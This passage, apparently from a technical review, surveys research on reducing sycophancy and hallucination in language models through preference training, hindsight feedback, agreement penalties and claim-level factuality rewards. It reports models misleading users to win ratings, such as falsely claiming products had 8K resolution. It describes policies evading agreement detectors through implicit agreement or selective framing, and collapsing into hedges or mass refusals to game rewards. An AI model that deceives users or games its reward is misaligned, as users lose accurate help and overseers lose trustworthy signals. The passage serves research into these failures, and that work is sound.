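The researchers started with about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. The final set had 45,000 pairs, 20,000 of which paired a factual answer with a false one. They trained seven open models and had GPT-4o-mini score their answers for factuality from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored below 5, first on held-out prompts from the same data and then on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts.

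| Model | Held-out: before | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
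| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

On the held-out prompts, F-DPO beat ordinary DPO for every model, though it still left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training. The AlpacaEval results are much less impressive, since F-DPO beat DPO for six of the seven models but mostly by avoiding the damage that DPO did. Qwen3-8B, which had the largest drop in errors on the held-out prompts, got slightly worse on AlpacaEval. Most of the models made few errors on AlpacaEval to begin with, so they had little room to improve, but the results are consistent with the worry that some of the gain is specific to the training data.

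Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a model could score well by learning which answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly. It also judged factuality rather loosely. In one printed example, it gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that played along with a request to break an agency's encryption and 9 to an answer that declined, mainly because the first was unethical. However, the researchers found a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human judgments on a sample of answers.

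TruthfulQA gives cleaner evidence because it has reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B picked the correct option on 50.0 percent of questions before training, 47.2 percent after ordinary DPO and 58.5 percent after F-DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues report this test for only one model, on 500 questions, but the 8.5-point gain from F-DPO is unlikely to be due to chance or to GPT-4o-mini's biases.

They also tested the two parts of the method separately on Qwen2.5-14B. Swapping alone reduced the error rate on held-out prompts from 8.0 percent to 3.6, the λ term alone to 3.2, and the two together to 0.8. The λ term helps even when the wrong answers are still marked as preferred, because Δh is −1 in those pairs. The formula then adds 100 to m and the push almost disappears, which in effect removes the mislabeled pairs from training.

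Relabeling requires one automated judgment per answer and can cover any pair whose facts the judge can assess. But F-DPO would leave the raters' mistaken preference in place if GPT-4o-mini shared their misconception, and could reverse a correct preference if GPT-4o-mini had a misconception of its own. The labeling prompt also instructed GPT-4o-mini to count vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, which could penalize an honest "I'm not sure". And an answer with one small error gets the same yes-or-no label as a wholly invented one, whereas methods such as FLAME rank answers by factual precision.

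### Asking after the outcome is known

A shopper who has just heard that a television has everything they asked for will probably rate the assistant highly, but may lower that rating after opening the box and finding a feature missing. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings at this later point, using simulated outcomes so that nobody suffered the consequences of bad advice.

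Let s be the relevant facts about the world, such as the television's resolution, and z the user's state of mind after the conversation. U is how well things turn out for the user, which depends on both, because z affects what the user decides to buy. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[\,U(s,z)\,], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

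where b is what the user believes about the facts and P is what the simulator assumes. The assistant can raise the immediate rating by changing the user's beliefs. It can't change P if the simulator never sees the conversation, so a false claim about the television earns nothing by itself.

In the main experiment, the assistant could see a table of three products and their features, but the simulated customer could not. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature was worth −1. A suitable purchase was worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 was worth 0.8. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning about the purchase. Training used no human feedback.

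With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the customers' choices fell below zero. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the products did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of model on 200 people. Right after deciding, participants rated the immediate-feedback model 3.74 out of 5 on average and the hindsight model 3.69. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64 percent for the immediate-feedback model and 23 percent for the hindsight model. A trial that collected only immediate ratings, like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update, would have shown almost no difference between the models.

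Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, but less of it carried over to sycophancy. On one benchmark, training only on shopping lowered the sycophancy rate from 68.5 percent to 66.7 percent with hindsight feedback and raised it to 70.0 percent with immediate feedback.

Each comparison needs a simulated decision and outcome, which are easy to produce when a table lists every product's features. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because the assistant's answer can't influence the simulator's errors. But those errors can still reward bad advice. For example, if a simulator were built on the false premise that antibiotics cure flu, its output would show a patient who took them recovering quickly and feeling grateful.

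Real hindsight might be no better in that case. Flu usually passes on its own, so a patient who took the leftover pills would probably recover and credit the pills. Later feedback exposes a false claim only if something goes noticeably wrong and the person connects it to the advice. Participants who didn't buy anything also found out nothing more about the products, so when they gave their later ratings, they had no new reason to penalize an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase.

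### Whether people should judge replies to their own prompts

A rater who shares the user's mistake may prefer an answer that agrees with it, and users who rate replies to their own prompts always share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 80 percent of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 40 percent of the time. If the author of the prompt does the labeling, agreement wins 80 percent of comparisons, and the log-odds are about 1.4. If other people do it and one in five shares the belief, agreement wins

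$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

of comparisons. The log-odds fall to about −0.1, so weak optimization would now reduce agreement. For a misconception that half the raters share, agreement would still win 60 percent of the time. Independent raters help most with unusual mistakes and least with popular ones.

Shapira and colleagues' experiments don't test the conjecture, because they score answers with existing reward models instead of comparing prompt authors with independent raters. A direct test would have both groups label the same pairs of answers, then train one reward model on each set of labels and compare how the models score agreement. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers hadn't written the prompts they judged and still sometimes chose the answer that agreed with the user, so independence alone wouldn't remove the bias. Raters who like supportive answers would still like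 them when the mistake is someone else's.

Independent labels cost more than thumbs ratings, which users give for free. They also leave out the judgment of the person who wrote the prompt, who knows best what they wanted and whether the reply was clear. Developers could keep that judgment by asking the user whether the answer was useful and asking someone else whether it was true.

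## Subtracting agreement from the reward

Better labels are slow to collect, and some bias toward agreement will probably survive in them. Developers can also accept a biased reward and take points off answers that endorse a user's false claim. Shapira and colleagues propose a corrected reward of this kind, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)\,F(x)$$

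Here A is 1 if answer y agrees with the claim in prompt x and 0 otherwise, F is 1 if that claim is false and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. An answer that agrees with the flu patient about antibiotics loses λ points. If another patient says that antibiotics don't work on flu, an answer that agrees loses nothing.

### How large the penalty has to be

As before, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^{sr}, where s is the strength of optimization. Let m₁ be the average multiplier of the original model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average for the rest. Taking λ off the score of every agreeing answer divides its multiplier by e^{sλ}. Agreement then stays at its original rate if the two averages come out equal, which happens when m₁e^{−sλ} = m₀. Solving for λ gives the smallest sufficient penalty:

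$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The maximum is there because a prompt needs no penalty if corrections already have the larger multipliers.

In the earlier worked example, agreeing answers scored 1.0, corrections scored 0.5, and training at a strength of 2 raised agreement from 30 to 54 percent. The formula gives a penalty of λ* = ½ log(e²/e) = 0.5. With that penalty, both kinds of answer score 0.5, and agreement returns to the original model's 30 percent because the penalty cancels only what training would have added. A penalty of 1 would reduce agreement to 14 percent, and a penalty of 2 to 2 percent.

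The penalty needed is less obvious when scores vary within a group. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers have the lower average score, but training at a strength of 2 would still raise agreement from 30 to 71 percent because of the charming ones. A penalty of about 0.86 on agreeing answers would keep agreement at 30 percent.

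Many other changes to the reward would also hold agreement at 30 percent, but Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the one the uncorrected reward would have produced. The penalty lowers the scores of all agreeing answers equally, so it leaves the proportions among agreeing answers and among corrections unchanged. Because the constraint applies only to the total share of agreeing answers, changing those proportions too would move the policy further without reducing agreement any more. The policy therefore keeps whatever it learned from the reward about clarity or usefulness within each group.

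The model also keeps the preference for charm that it learned from the reward. In the last example, the penalty brings agreement back to 30 percent, but 98 percent of the agreeing answers are now the charming kind, compared with 10 percent before training. Users would get false answers as often as before, and those answers would be more appealing.

Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all prompts with false claims, chosen to keep average agreement at its original level. Agreement can still rise on individual prompts. Suppose two equally common prompts both start at 30 percent agreement, and agreement has a score advantage of 1 on the first and none on the second. At a strength of 2, a shared penalty of about 0.6 keeps the average at 30 percent, but agreement rises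 to 49 percent on the first prompt and falls to 11 percent on the second.

Shapira and colleagues describe their analysis of this penalty as theoretical, and they did not train a model with it. They consider reducing sycophancy fairly easy given a reliable detector of agreement. They leave to future work the harder question of whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of preference training.

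The formula also assumes that someone knows whether the user's claim is false (F). A developer with an answer key could reward correct answers directly, so the penalty makes most sense for prompts built around known misconceptions, where nobody has graded the possible replies.

### Detecting agreement

A training run may produce millions of answers, so software has to detect which ones agree with the user. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) did this with a linear probe on the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an answer. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs a score. The researchers labeled about 400 examples and trained the probe on 80 percent of them. It classified 94 percent of the rest correctly. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

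To test the corrected reward, the researchers asked a model for feedback on 300 poems and varied whether the user claimed to like or dislike the poem. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than feedback given without a stated opinion. The difference between the "like" and "dislike" cases measured how far the user's taste affected the feedback. The researchers then used best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, selecting by the ordinary reward increased the difference, while selecting by the corrected reward reduced it. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the ordinary reward already reduced the difference, and the corrected reward reduced it more sharply.

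This early result showed that a penalty can work on a narrow task. Praising a poem because the user likes it isn't the same as endorsing a false claim, and the researchers didn't measure whether the feedback became less useful. Best-of-N is also an easier test for a probe than reinforcement learning, because it only selects among answers the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can teach the model to write new kinds of answers that happen to get a low probe score.

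The probe's score has no fixed limits and can be negative, in which case subtracting it adds to the reward. In the formula above, the most an answer can gain by not agreeing is to avoid a penalty of λ. With a probe, an answer scoring −6 gets 5λ more reward than one scoring −1, which could outweigh the reward for being correct. The lower-scoring answer isn't necessarily less sycophantic, since the probe was trained only to separate two groups of examples.

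A language model used as a judge to grade text can produce a bounded score and follow written instructions about difficult cases. Under the rubric in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a polite opening such as "I understand why you might think that" does not count as sycophantic if a correction follows. An answer that begins "You are right" and then explains why the user is wrong often does count, because the agreement is misleading. Answers that change the subject or claim not to know go into a third category, neither sycophantic nor a correction.

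Judges can be inconsistent as well as expensive. In a check on 20 poems, Papadatos and Freedman found that reversing the order of two comments changed GPT-4's judgment of which was more positive 17.5 percent of the time. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

A small classifier takes less compute to run than a judge. One common type reads two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the classifier estimates that an answer implies the user's opinion, the answer loses points.

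### Getting around the detector

A policy can avoid the penalty by correcting the user or by writing something that the detector doesn't recognize as agreement, and the reward is the same either way. For example, the reply "Take them with food and don't skip a dose" accepts the flu patient's belief that antibiotics work on flu without stating it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether a cue from the user makes the model's judgment worse, since this can happen without explicit agreement.

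Selective framing is harder to catch. An answer could mention that antibiotics have saved millions of lives and that some people with flu develop bacterial infections that need them. Both statements are true, but together they will probably encourage a patient who wants to take the leftover pills. Shapira and colleagues point out that such framing makes it hard to tell neutrality from soft endorsement, and that optimizing against any practical detector risks exploiting its errors. Developers can add these cases to a judge's rubric, but training against the new rubric may teach the policy to exploit whatever the rubric still misses.

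The policy can also stop taking positions. A is 0 for an evasive answer as well as for a correction, so the formula subtracts nothing from either. In the flu example at a strength of 1, the smallest sufficient penalty is about 0.40. It lowers the agreeing answer from 39 to 30 percent and makes every other answer, including "I'm not sure", about 15 percent more common.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, ran into this problem when they trained models with GRPO. Their prompts combined a question, a passage of evidence and a user's opinion, asserted with varying degrees of authority. Each of the 800 questions had two passages supporting opposite answers, and the researchers recorded the model's answers with each passage when there was no pressure. A small classifier then compared these answers with the ones the model gave under pressure.

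Two terms in the reward favored answers that stayed consistent with the answer given without pressure. A vague answer could still score reasonably well on these because it contradicts nothing. So a third term rewarded taking the position the evidence supported when it went against the user, and a fourth penalized agreeing with the user's opinion or using noncommittal language. Questions in mathematics and physics had a fifth term for factual correctness.

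Even so, the policy could collapse into short, hedged answers. Without a minimum length, the average answer fell below 60 tokens (word fragments) by step 400. GRPO compares answers within a group, so near-identical hedges also provided almost no training signal. The researchers prevented the collapse by first fine-tuning the model on the unpressured answers and by using a fairly strong KL penalty.

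The trained models were less affected by pressure. On opinion questions, the average probability that Mistral-7B's answers under low and high pressure contradicted each other fell from 0.081 to 0.049, and its score for hedging and agreement fell from 0.096 to 0.042. These measurements use the same kind of classifier as the reward, so the improvement could partly reflect the model learning to satisfy the classifier. Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test provides better evidence because it applies pressure in forms absent from the training prompts. On that test, sycophancy after a user suggested a wrong answer fell by up to 17 points.

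The design has two weaknesses as a way of rewarding accuracy. First, at most one of two opposite answers to a physics question can be true, so a model that follows whichever passage it receives will sometimes follow a false one. Second, Mohsin and colleagues apply the agreement penalty even when the evidence supports the user. Other parts of the reward favor agreement in that case, so the overall incentive depends on how the parts are weighted.

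### OpenAI's sycophancy reward

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. For its next major model, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

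On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

The trials with real users are useful evidence because a model could do well on the fixed conversations by learning their style. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the sycophancy reward. OpenAI's account of this reward also leaves out the scoring rubric, how heavily the reward was weighted against others, and how often the model disagreed with users who were right. That last rate matters because a model that contradicted everyone could get an excellent sycophancy score.

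### Disagreeing with users who are right

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) labels a response incorrect disagreement if, for example, the user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model says it is 5. Penalizing agreement can train a model to make this error if the penalty isn't reliably limited to false claims. Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30 percent of the time and with a true one 90 percent of the time, and the reward is 0.5 higher for agreeing than for disagreeing in both cases. The table shows how often the model agrees after training at a strength of 2 if the penalty applies whether or not the user is right.

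| Penalty λ | Agreement with the false claim | Agreement with the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | 14% | 77% |
| 2 | 2% | 31% |

A small penalty on agreement does little harm because the model starts out agreeing with most true claims. The harm grows quickly when a developer tries to push sycophancy close to zero.

While training their probe, Papadatos and Freedman noticed that using only matters of opinion, with agreement labeled sycophantic, taught it to penalize any agreement, which could include agreeing that the earth is round. They added movie reviews with known labels and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. One-sided data can also cause the opposite error. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that learned to confirm incorrect answers after training on arithmetic problems where the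 user's answer was always correct.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured overcorrection in three models with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly, had the user tentatively suggest the correct answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. The table compares this acceptance rate with the models' accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer. Each range covers the three models.

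| Method | Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning, no training | 4–9% | 61–75% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data against sycophancy | 20–24% | 27–47% |
| GRPO | 28–37% | 36–50% |
| SMART | 43–50% | 65–80% |

Fine-tuning on synthetic data of the kind Wei and colleagues introduced made the models somewhat better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they then rejected most of the right ones. Beigi and colleagues don't report how many corrections the original models accepted with an ordinary prompt, so the first row is the closest available baseline. The models in that row accepted most corrections, but they also accepted nearly every other suggestion.

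SMART, the researchers' own method, did much better on both measures. It searches through possible chains of reasoning and rewards each step for making the model more certain of the correct answer, with a further reward if the final answer is correct. None of the four methods subtracts a penalty for agreement, so the table doesn't show how much overcorrection such a penalty would cause. The results do suggest that a reward based on the correct answer can avoid the trade-off, though SMART needs an answer key to compute that reward.

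Reducing a model's tendency to agree can also make it agree less with correct facts, and a test can easily miss this side effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) changed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model directly, without training it on a reward. He computed the average difference between its activations when it disagreed and when it agreed, then added that difference while the model wrote its answers. On topics where the model had agreed with two opposing opinions, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89 percent. Agreement with correct facts also fell, by 14 to 20 percent depending on the averaging method. The model almost never agreed that the earth was flat even before the change, so a test containing only false factual claims would have shown no side effect.

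*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) examines what happens when a user objects to an answer without giving a reason. In one small model, a similar intervention cut the rate at which the model abandoned right answers from 6.1 percent to zero. But the share of wrong answers it corrected after an objection also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and overall accuracy stayed the same. In this test, the model had to answer without reasoning first.

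The same model behaved quite differently when it could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering again. It abandoned 13.6 percent of its right answers but corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If a is the accuracy before the objection, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected, the change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

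so objections help when a is below c/(c + k). For this model that threshold was 76 percent, and its initial accuracy was 66 percent. A penalty on every change of answer would therefore have discouraged behavior that made the model more accurate overall. Lee recommends allowing full replies and reporting both rates. The same would be sensible when training with a penalty, because a model that gets no room to check an objection can only learn a general habit of yielding or refusing to yield.

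## Rewarding factual claims

A penalty on agreement works only if someone can tell what the user believes and whether it is false. Another approach scores the answer without considering the user's beliefs. Software splits the answer into separate factual claims, looks for evidence on each one, and rewards the model according to how many are supported. An agreeable tone doesn't raise the reward, and repeating the user's opinion raises it only if the evidence supports that opinion.

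### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model tells the flu patient: "A virus causes flu, and antibiotics don't act on viruses. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. Most people get over flu within a day." The reply makes four claims, and all but the last are true.

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) describes a typical way to check such an answer. A language model splits each sentence into single statements and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. For example, it would change "They don't act on viruses" to "Antibiotics don't act on viruses". The model writes a search query for each statement, and a retrieval system returns the three most relevant passages from Wikipedia. After at most two searches, the model labels the statement "supported" or "not supported". "Not supported" can mean that the passages contradict the statement or just that they don't mention it.

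Two automatic checkers of this kind, FActScore and VeriScore, appear in most of the research. Researchers designed FActScore for biographies. The later VeriScore searches the web and extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It might extract nothing from "Take the pills for a week", even though that advice assumes that antibiotics treat flu.

If an answer makes T claims and S of them have support, its factual precision is S/T, or 75 percent in the example. A model can reach perfect precision by making one safe claim. A score called F1@K therefore combines precision with a measure of recall, which rises until the answer contains K supported claims:

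$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

With K = 20, an answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.10. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.53, and one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.80. Someone has to choose K, though, and no single number of facts suits every question.

### Training on what the model already knows

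Training a model on answers from a better-informed source can make it less factual, as Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME*. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write biographies, and its average precision was 39.1 percent without relevant documents and 55.4 percent with them. After they fine-tuned the model on the biographies it had written with documents, its precision without documents fell to 35.7 percent. Fine-tuning on biographies it had written without documents gave 37.9 percent.

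The difference was much larger with DPO. When the model wrote the preferred biographies with documents and the rejected ones without them, precision fell to 23.5 percent. When it wrote both without documents and a checker picked the more precise one as preferred, precision rose to 41.6 percent. Lin and colleagues think the documents contained facts the model didn't know, so imitating biographies based on them taught it to make claims beyond its knowledge.

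FLAME, their full method, therefore trains on the model's own answers when a prompt asks for facts. The model classifies the prompts itself. A request for a brief history of coffee counts as fact-seeking, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. Supervised fine-tuning pairs fact-seeking prompts with answers sampled from the pretrained model, and other prompts with human-written answers.

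For DPO, the model writes several answers to every prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest helpfulness reward form a preference pair. Fact-seeking prompts also get a second pair, the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision. Lin and colleagues discard this pair if its answers differ too much in helpfulness. They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In the table, the win rate is the share of general prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to one from the model trained with ordinary DPO.

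| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary DPO (helpfulness pairs) | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50% |
| DPO on factuality pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Ordinary DPO made the model much more helpful according to the judge, but added about eight wrong claims to each biography and fewer than four correct ones. The helpfulness reward favored long, detailed answers. Training only on factuality pairs cut the errors but raised the win rate much less than ordinary DPO did. FLAME appeared to avoid this trade-off, partly by having the model write less about obscure people.

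### Labeling each sentence

A preference between two long answers is a crude signal because the better answer usually contains some errors and the worse one some truths. Ordinary DPO makes every sentence of the preferred answer more likely, including the false ones. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave those sentences out of the calculation. A detector labels each sentence as correct or false, and the answer with the larger share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one. The quantity m in the DPO loss, which measures how far the policy has moved toward the preferred answer, becomes

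$$m = \sum_{\text{correct sentences, preferred}} \log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \; - \sum_{\text{false sentences, rejected}} \log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}$$

where π(s) is the probability of sentence s given the prompt and the sentences before it. If the flu answer above were the preferred one, the sentence about getting over flu within a day would drop out.

Training with masked DPO raised the share of correct sentences from an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.2 to 77.5 percent, as judged by the same detector that labeled the training data. Ordinary DPO reached 68.4 percent. The gain on the same questions was much smaller when measured with FActScore, which was not used in training. That score rose from 19.4 to 25.6 percent, compared with 23.4 for ordinary DPO. The mask seems to help, but most of the 28-point improvement may be specific to the detector. On biographies,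 precision rose from 30.3 to 39.4 percent. Wrong claims per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

Huang and Chen's method, FactAlign, had nearly the opposite effect. It needs no preference pairs, only a label of good or bad for each answer and each sentence. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good if all its claims have support. F1@100 encourages longer answers because it keeps rising until an answer contains 100 supported claims. A 2-billion-parameter model's F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but its precision rose only from 77.4 to 79.6 percent, while the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. With an 8-billion-parameter model, more of the gain came from precision, which rose from 71.9 to 78.5 percent.

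### Precision, detail and relevance

FLAME and Mask-DPO collect their preference data before training, and FactAlign refreshes its data between rounds. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, check answers during training, so the model learns from whatever it is currently writing. They used a variant of GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, after first teaching it to write out its reasoning before answering. In the notation used here, the reward is

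$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also makes longer answers score slightly higher at the same precision. With 8 supported claims out of 10, the first term is 8/11 ≈ 0.73, and with 16 out of 20 it is 16/21 ≈ 0.76.

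The formula also determines when an uncertain claim is worth making. If a new claim has probability q of having support, it raises the expected first term whenever

$$\frac{S+q}{T+2} > \frac{S}{T+1}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

A model with 8 supported claims out of 10 raises its expected score on the first term by adding any claim that is more than 73 percent likely to be supported. A model that has made no claims scores 0 on this term, so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being supported raises its expected score. If the model is asked about a person it has never heard of, "I don't know" is therefore the worst answer on this term.

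Chen and colleagues tried several combinations of the three terms. The table shows averages over six sets of fact-seeking prompts, with GPT-4o judging the win rate against the original model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
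| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision produced the answers the judge favored least. It had learned to add general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. When asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, a model in an early experiment described him as an immigration attorney, reported having no details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

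Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone, but brought the win rate back above 50 percent. Chen and colleagues chose this combination, without the detail term, for their main model. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and its answers contained 23 percent more supported claims. DPO on similar data gave almost the same precision, 67.8 percent, but a win rate of only 37.8 percent.

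Training and the final evaluation used different language models to check claims, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned one checker's quirks. But both checkers follow the VeriScore procedure and would share its weaknesses, and no person verified the claims.

Human checking would have cost an estimated $4 per answer. Training used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so a single run would have cost about $64,000 to check. The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes per answer, so checking all 16,000 one at a time would take about 22 days. Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running many steps in parallel. Checking alone used 32 high-end graphics processors, compared with 40 for training the model and generating its answers.

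### Repeating the experiments

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign and Chen and colleagues' method, which it calls FactGRPO. It also includes two methods for short questions with an answer key.

*KnowRL* (2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and for the facts in the model's reasoning. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. FAITH (2026) has a model answer each training question several times and uses the consistency of the answers to estimate whether it has learned the fact. FAITH adds this estimate to the prompt and uses it to set a reward between −2 and 2.

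Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each experiment in its original setup, though they often had to replace missing code or data. The table shows some of the published results next to theirs.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, precision on biographies compared with ordinary training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
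| FactAlign, F1@100 of a retrained 2-billion-parameter model | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, accuracy on SimpleQA, excluding refusals | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| FAITH, average precision on questions it should know | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Amatya and colleagues found that FLAME made the model more factual than ordinary training did, but they could not reproduce the claim that it does so without reducing helpfulness. They had to use substitutes for the original reward models, which were unavailable, and the original judge, which OpenAI had retired. These substitutions may account for some of the difference in results.

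Amatya and colleagues' FactAlign result understates the method's benefit because they left out the general-purpose preference data used in the original training. Huang and Chen had themselves found no gain without that data. When Amatya and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model that Huang and Chen had released, its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher than the starting model's, and it made 19 percent fewer unsupported claims.

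Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL's published accuracy gain, but the trained model was far less useful than the accuracy figures suggest. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions, the model's refusals rose from 10 to 93 percent and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy rose because refusals are not counted, and two correct out of 35 attempts is a higher rate than nine out of 449. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97 percent of the time. It kept answering only when they began with supervised fine-tuning and used the lower learning rate given in the KnowRL paper.

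For FactGRPO, they could run only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose slightly and the number of supported claims fell. They acknowledge that these results reflect only about a tenth of the training and don't test the full method. Their FAITH model never declined to answer a question on three of its four test sets and almost never did on the fourth, although the system had classified 17 to 56 percent of the questions as unknown to it.

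### Five methods on one model

Published results are hard to compare because each method started from a different model and used its own test. Amatya and colleagues therefore applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B and evaluated them the same way. Precision in the table is an average over answers, and an answer with no claims counts as zero. The last column leaves out claims that a language model classified as irrelevant to the prompt.

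| Model | Correct on TruthfulQA | Claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
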